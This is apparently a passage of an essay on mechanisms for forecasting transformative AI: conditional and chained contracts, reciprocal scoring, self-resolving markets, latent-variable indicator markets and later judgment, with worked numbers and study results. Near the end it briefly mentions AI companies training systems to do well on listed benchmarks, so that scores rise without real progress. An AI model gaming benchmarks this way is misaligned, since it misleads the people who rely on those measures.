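A conditional contract puts a price on the link itself. It counts only if a stated condition is met, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. Suppose an exchange calls the decline in computing costs "fast" if the halving time between 2026 and 2029 is under two years. It lists two contracts on transformative AI by 2040, one that counts only if the decline is fast and one that counts only if it is slow. The first trades at 60 cents and the second at 40. If the chance of a fast decline is 30%, the overall forecast is

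0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%

In early 2030, when everyone knows the rate, the forecast moves to 60% or 40%. Before then, every 10-point change in the chance of a fast decline moves the forecast by 2 points.

Even with a move from 46% to 60%, learning the rate would remove only about 2.5% of the uncertainty about transformative AI by 2040, according to McCaslin and colleagues' measure. The superforecasters' better questions on extinction score in the same range.

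Traders could keep the prices consistent, but they would earn little by doing so. If an ordinary contract on transformative AI by 2040 cost 55 cents, a trader could sell it, buy both conditional contracts, and add a fifth of a contract on a fast decline. She would make 9 cents whatever happened, but about a dollar of her money would stay on the exchange until 2040, so her return would be less than 1% a year. The conditional contracts also involve the same long wait, unclear definition, and uncertainty about what a dollar will be worth as the ordinary one.

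The gap between 60 and 40 cents also doesn't show that cheap computing causes transformative AI. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate this problem with COVID-19 mask mandates. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

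With computing, the hidden cause could be a boom in AI research and investment. Suppose the chance of a boom is two in three if computing costs fall fast and one in three if they fall slowly. Suppose also that transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 in a boom and a 20% chance otherwise, whatever chips cost. The contract conditional on costs falling fast should then trade at 60 cents and the other at 40 cents, even though cheaper chips don't make transformative AI any more likely.

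The link could even be reversed. In 2026, demand for AI pushed up the price of renting chips. If traders expect rapid progress to cause more shortages, they could pay more for the contract that counts only when costs fall slowly, even though expensive chips make AI harder to train.

A correlation is enough for a forecaster who only wants to update her estimate, but a government that subsidized chips because of one might be paying for an effect that doesn't exist.

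### A chain of one-year contracts

An exchange could shorten the wait by splitting the long contract into a chain of one-year contracts. The 2027 contract pays $1 if transformative AI arrives that year. If it doesn't, the contract pays the price of the 2028 contract at the end of 2027. Each later contract works the same way until the last one, for 2040, which pays $1 or nothing. If a trader buys the 2027 contract at 46 cents and the 2028 contract is trading at 52 cents a year later, the trader gets 52 cents without waiting for 2040.

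She gets paid for predicting the market's next price, which may be just as wrong as the current one. Suppose the true chance is 2%, but every contract in the chain trades at 15 cents. If she buys No at 85 cents, she gets 85 cents back after a year and loses the interest she could have earned. To profit from knowing the true chance, she has to buy No again every year until the end of the chain.

The no-trade band is therefore as wide as for a single long contract. A trader with an ordinary five-year contract can already sell it after a year, so the chain adds little.

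The chain of contracts does have practical advantages. A trader doesn't need to find a buyer at the end of the year, and an exchange can replace an outdated test when it writes the next contract, though the earlier price becomes a forecast of a slightly different event. The chain also works well when opinion moves steadily towards the truth, because a trader who is ahead of the others makes money every year.

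A payment problem with the last contract in the chain affects all the earlier ones. If the last Yes contract is worthless because it is about human extinction, every earlier contract is worthless too. If the last contract is priced too low because traders expect AI to make them rich, each earlier contract will be a forecast of a price that is too low.

### Predicting the other team

Some questions have no answer that anyone could ever look up. One is how many deaths a mask mandate would prevent if the government introduced it immediately and nothing else changed. Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for such questions, and for ones whose answers are decades away. It works like this:

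1. An organizer recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Each forecaster researches the question and submits a number.
3. The organizer finds the median forecast of each team.
4. Each forecaster wins a prize, which is larger the closer her number is to the other team's median.

The organizer can pay the prizes within days, even if the question is about 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

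They could agree on something else. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if their answers match. They could all write zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. Each answer is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing her answer alone. But suppose one of the three, Anna, always builds the serious model, and the other two know that someone in the group does. If the prize is worth the effort and everyone who builds the model expects to reach the same answer, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

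Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which a forecaster does best by reporting her honest estimate. Each forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, so she reports a weighted average of her best guess at the truth and her best guess at the other forecasters' average. The model assumes that she knows only her own research and that it is right on average, so both guesses equal her own estimate, and she reports that.

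The result depends on forecasters having no information in common. Suppose a famous report predicts transformative AI in 2050, while a forecaster's own research points to 2035. She trusts both equally, so her honest estimate is about 2042. But she knows the other team has read the report too, so she expects their median to be later than 2042 and moves her answer towards 2050. The others reason the same way. If they care only about the prize, in equilibrium everybody repeats the report's prediction.

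Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same problem in a game that pays two people for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player will probably write that. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But whoever finds it must persuade about half her team, because one person's forecast hardly moves the median.

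Forecasters could also cheat by contacting a friend on the other team, or adjust their answers because they think the other team is biased. The proposed safeguards include keeping teams anonymous, using more than two teams, and choosing forecasters whose records suggest they aren't biased.

### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Each person answered ten questions about things such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. One group competed for $100 prizes for being closest to what happened. A second group competed to be closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the third group, a lottery decided the prizes.

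| Basis for the prize | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, whole distributions |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better. On central forecasts, the group that predicted the superforecasters did as well as the group that predicted events, but it did slightly worse on whole distributions (*p* = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

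This is encouraging, but the experiment left out the hardest part of the method. The superforecasters were competing for a prize based on actual outcomes, so the second group's target was tied to the truth. Lehmann notes that in the core idea, two similar groups predict each other instead. On a question about 2100, neither group could be scored against the truth. The test questions also settled within a month, so participants had plenty of recent data.

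In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted how policies such as mask mandates would change the number of COVID-19 deaths. Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting recommendations were sound in hindsight, although nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments didn't choose.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. He found the evidence for these methods sparse and weak, and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Many are so complicated that participants don't understand what they are being paid for. Reciprocal scoring is simpler than most, and Lehmann calls its results very promising. A related study of Australian film revenues had less promising results. Forecasters did better than random guessing when the prize depended on the group's median, but they did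 much better on a different set of questions, where the prize depended on actual revenue. Those questions may have been easier.

Reciprocal scoring could also fill the gap in the conditional trees. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using it to score both long-range forecasts and estimates of how informative a question is. A market could then forecast near-term AI revenue, while two teams compete to estimate how much that revenue should change the long-range forecast.

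### A market that settles on its own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn the same idea into a market. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and enter a new probability that adds what they know. After each forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. When it does, the last forecast replaces the real outcome, and traders earn money for having moved the market towards that forecast.

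If the market stood at *q*₀ before a trader's forecast, she moved it to *q*, and the last forecast is *r*, she receives

*r* × ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

multiplied by some sum of money, say $100. A trader who moves the market from 30% to 50% gains $17 if the last forecast is 60% and loses $8 if it is 30%. The final few traders get a flat fee, because there are too few people after them to judge their forecasts fairly. If the organizer wants 50 traders to be scored and ten to get the flat fee on average, the market should close with a chance of one in 60 after each forecast.

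A trader might try to mislead the last forecaster, who can see her forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this stops being worthwhile when enough people with independent information trade between the two. If every trader has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time, their formula guarantees that 45 later traders are enough to bring her expectation of the last forecast within one percentage point of her own belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149 later traders.

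Under certain conditions, honesty is an equilibrium, which means nobody can expect to gain by lying if everybody else is honest. The traders must be rational and indifferent to risk. Each must have at least a little independent information, but none can have a decisive clue. They must also start from the same beliefs, so that they would agree if they had the same information. There are other equilibria. Everyone could repeat the same forecast, but nobody would earn anything because nobody would improve on the previous forecast. Less plausibly, they could all swap the meanings of Yes and No.

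Srinivasan and colleagues did not run an experiment, and they call testing the most important next step. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the design the clearest candidate so far for a related problem, but criticizes the power it gives to the last trader. If anyone could join, adversaries might manipulate the market, because its forecasts would no longer be independent. For example, one person could open 45 accounts.

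The paper's other objection, which is more serious for AI, is that when traders start from different beliefs, the market doesn't generally reward them for reporting what they believe. People who have read the same arguments about AI disagree enormously. If a trader thinks transformative AI by 2040 is 80% likely, but expects the last trader to say 30% whatever evidence she provides, she earns most by entering 30%.

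### When everyone makes the same mistake

Neither a self-resolving market nor a reciprocal contest can correct an error that all the forecasters share. In 2022, a group of superforecasters expected a dollar to buy 1.7 times as much computing after three years, but the measured trend gives 3.4. If two teams of them had been predicting each other's answers, someone who knew enough to answer 3.4 would have lost to everyone who answered 1.7, whereas an ordinary market would eventually have paid her for being right.

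Adding forecasters doesn't help if they all rely on the same trend or read the same writers. The problem could get worse if AI systems do the forecasting, because 45 copies of one language model given the same web pages provide closer to one independent forecast than 45.

An organizer could reduce the risk by adding some outside evidence to the settlement. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) suggests an experiment that would add tests, audits, other people's judgments and real outcomes one at a time. It would measure how much information each adds, and how much each lets forecasters influence their own scores. Until someone runs such experiments, agreement between two teams is good evidence of what well-informed people think, but weaker evidence of when transformative AI will arrive.

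### Inferring progress from many indicators

Another approach still uses real outcomes but doesn't rely on a single test. It treats the overall level of AI progress as a latent variable, which is something nobody can observe directly but which affects many things people can measure. An exchange could list benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, employment figures and robot trial results, and publish a statistical model of how each depends on overall progress. Once the results are in, it would pay according to the level of progress the model estimates.

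In a simple version, AI progress up to 2030 is either fast or slow, with equal probability at the start. The exchange uses ten indicators, each with an 80% chance of a Yes under fast progress and a 30% chance under slow progress. Every Yes multiplies the odds of fast progress by 8/3, and every No multiplies them by 2/7. With eight Yeses, the probability of fast progress is 99.5%, so a contract on fast progress pays 99.5 cents. If one of those Yeses should have been ruled a No, the contract should have paid 95.7 cents, an error of 3.8 cents, whereas one bad ruling on an ordinary contract can cost a trader the whole dollar.

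The calculation assumes that the indicators are independent once we know whether progress is fast. If all ten measure the same skill, they count as one indicator, and ten Yeses justify a probability of only 73%. McCaslin and colleagues' survey shows how much indicators can overlap. Multiplying the superforecasters' average increases in risk for four events gives a factor of about 1,400, but when they considered all four together, they raised the risk by a factor of only 10.7. A few extreme answers inflate the first number, and the second comes from a later survey, but the gap is far too large for the four events to be independent signs.

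Whoever writes the model therefore has a lot of influence over who wins. The model may also become outdated. If AI companies train their systems to do well on the listed benchmarks, scores will rise without the progress they used to indicate. If all the indicators settle by 2030, the market measures progress only up to then, and someone still has to judge how likely that progress makes transformative AI by 2040.

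### Judging the forecasts afterwards

An organizer could also record forecasts now and let better-informed judges settle them later. The judges might be historians, a resolution council, or an AI system more capable than today's. They could use everything that happened in the meantime, so the question wouldn't need a precise test written years in advance. They could even give an opinion on whether cheaper computing had caused AI to arrive sooner.

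Judges wouldn't have to resolve every question. Lehmann notes that forecasters still have a reason to be honest even if their answers might not be checked. If each answer requires a research project, the judges could pick one question in ten at random and pay forecasters ten times as much for it.

This works only if the chance that a forecast is checked doesn't depend on the true answer. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who pays an employee to estimate the risk that their firm will go bankrupt. If the firm can pay her only when it survives, her best answer is zero. Relying on an AI judge that doesn't exist yet creates the opposite bias. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 and an 80% chance that it ever arrives. If only an AGI can judge her forecast, she is scored only in that 80% of cases, so she should answer 50%.

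The main objection is that few people will work hard for a reward so distant and uncertain. Suppose an organizer promises the best forecaster $100,000 after an evaluation in ten years, and the evaluation has a 20% chance of happening. With interest at 4%, the prize is worth about $13,500 today to someone who is sure to win it, and $1,350 to someone with one chance in ten. A professional would probably not spend a month on research for that. Investing the prize money in shares would help make up for the long wait, but not for the 80% chance that the evaluation never happens. An organizer who can't make the evaluation more likely may do better to pay good forecasters for their time.

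| Remedy | Delay | Definition | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term questions | Removed for the events, but not for their link to the long forecast | Easier, though some events need a panel to judge them | Removed for the events |
| Conditional contracts | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Chained contracts | Payouts come yearly, but correcting a wrong price can take as long as before | Remains, though each new contract can update the test | Remains, because earlier prices depend on the last one |
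| Reciprocal scoring | Removed | Nobody has to rule, but both teams must have the same event in mind | Removed |
| Self-resolving markets | Removed | Nobody has to rule, but traders must have the same event in mind | Removed |
| Latent-variable markets | Removed only if the indicators settle early | Reduced, because one bad ruling matters less | Removed only if the indicators settle early |
| Judgment afterwards | Remains | Mostly removed, if traders trust the judge | Remains |
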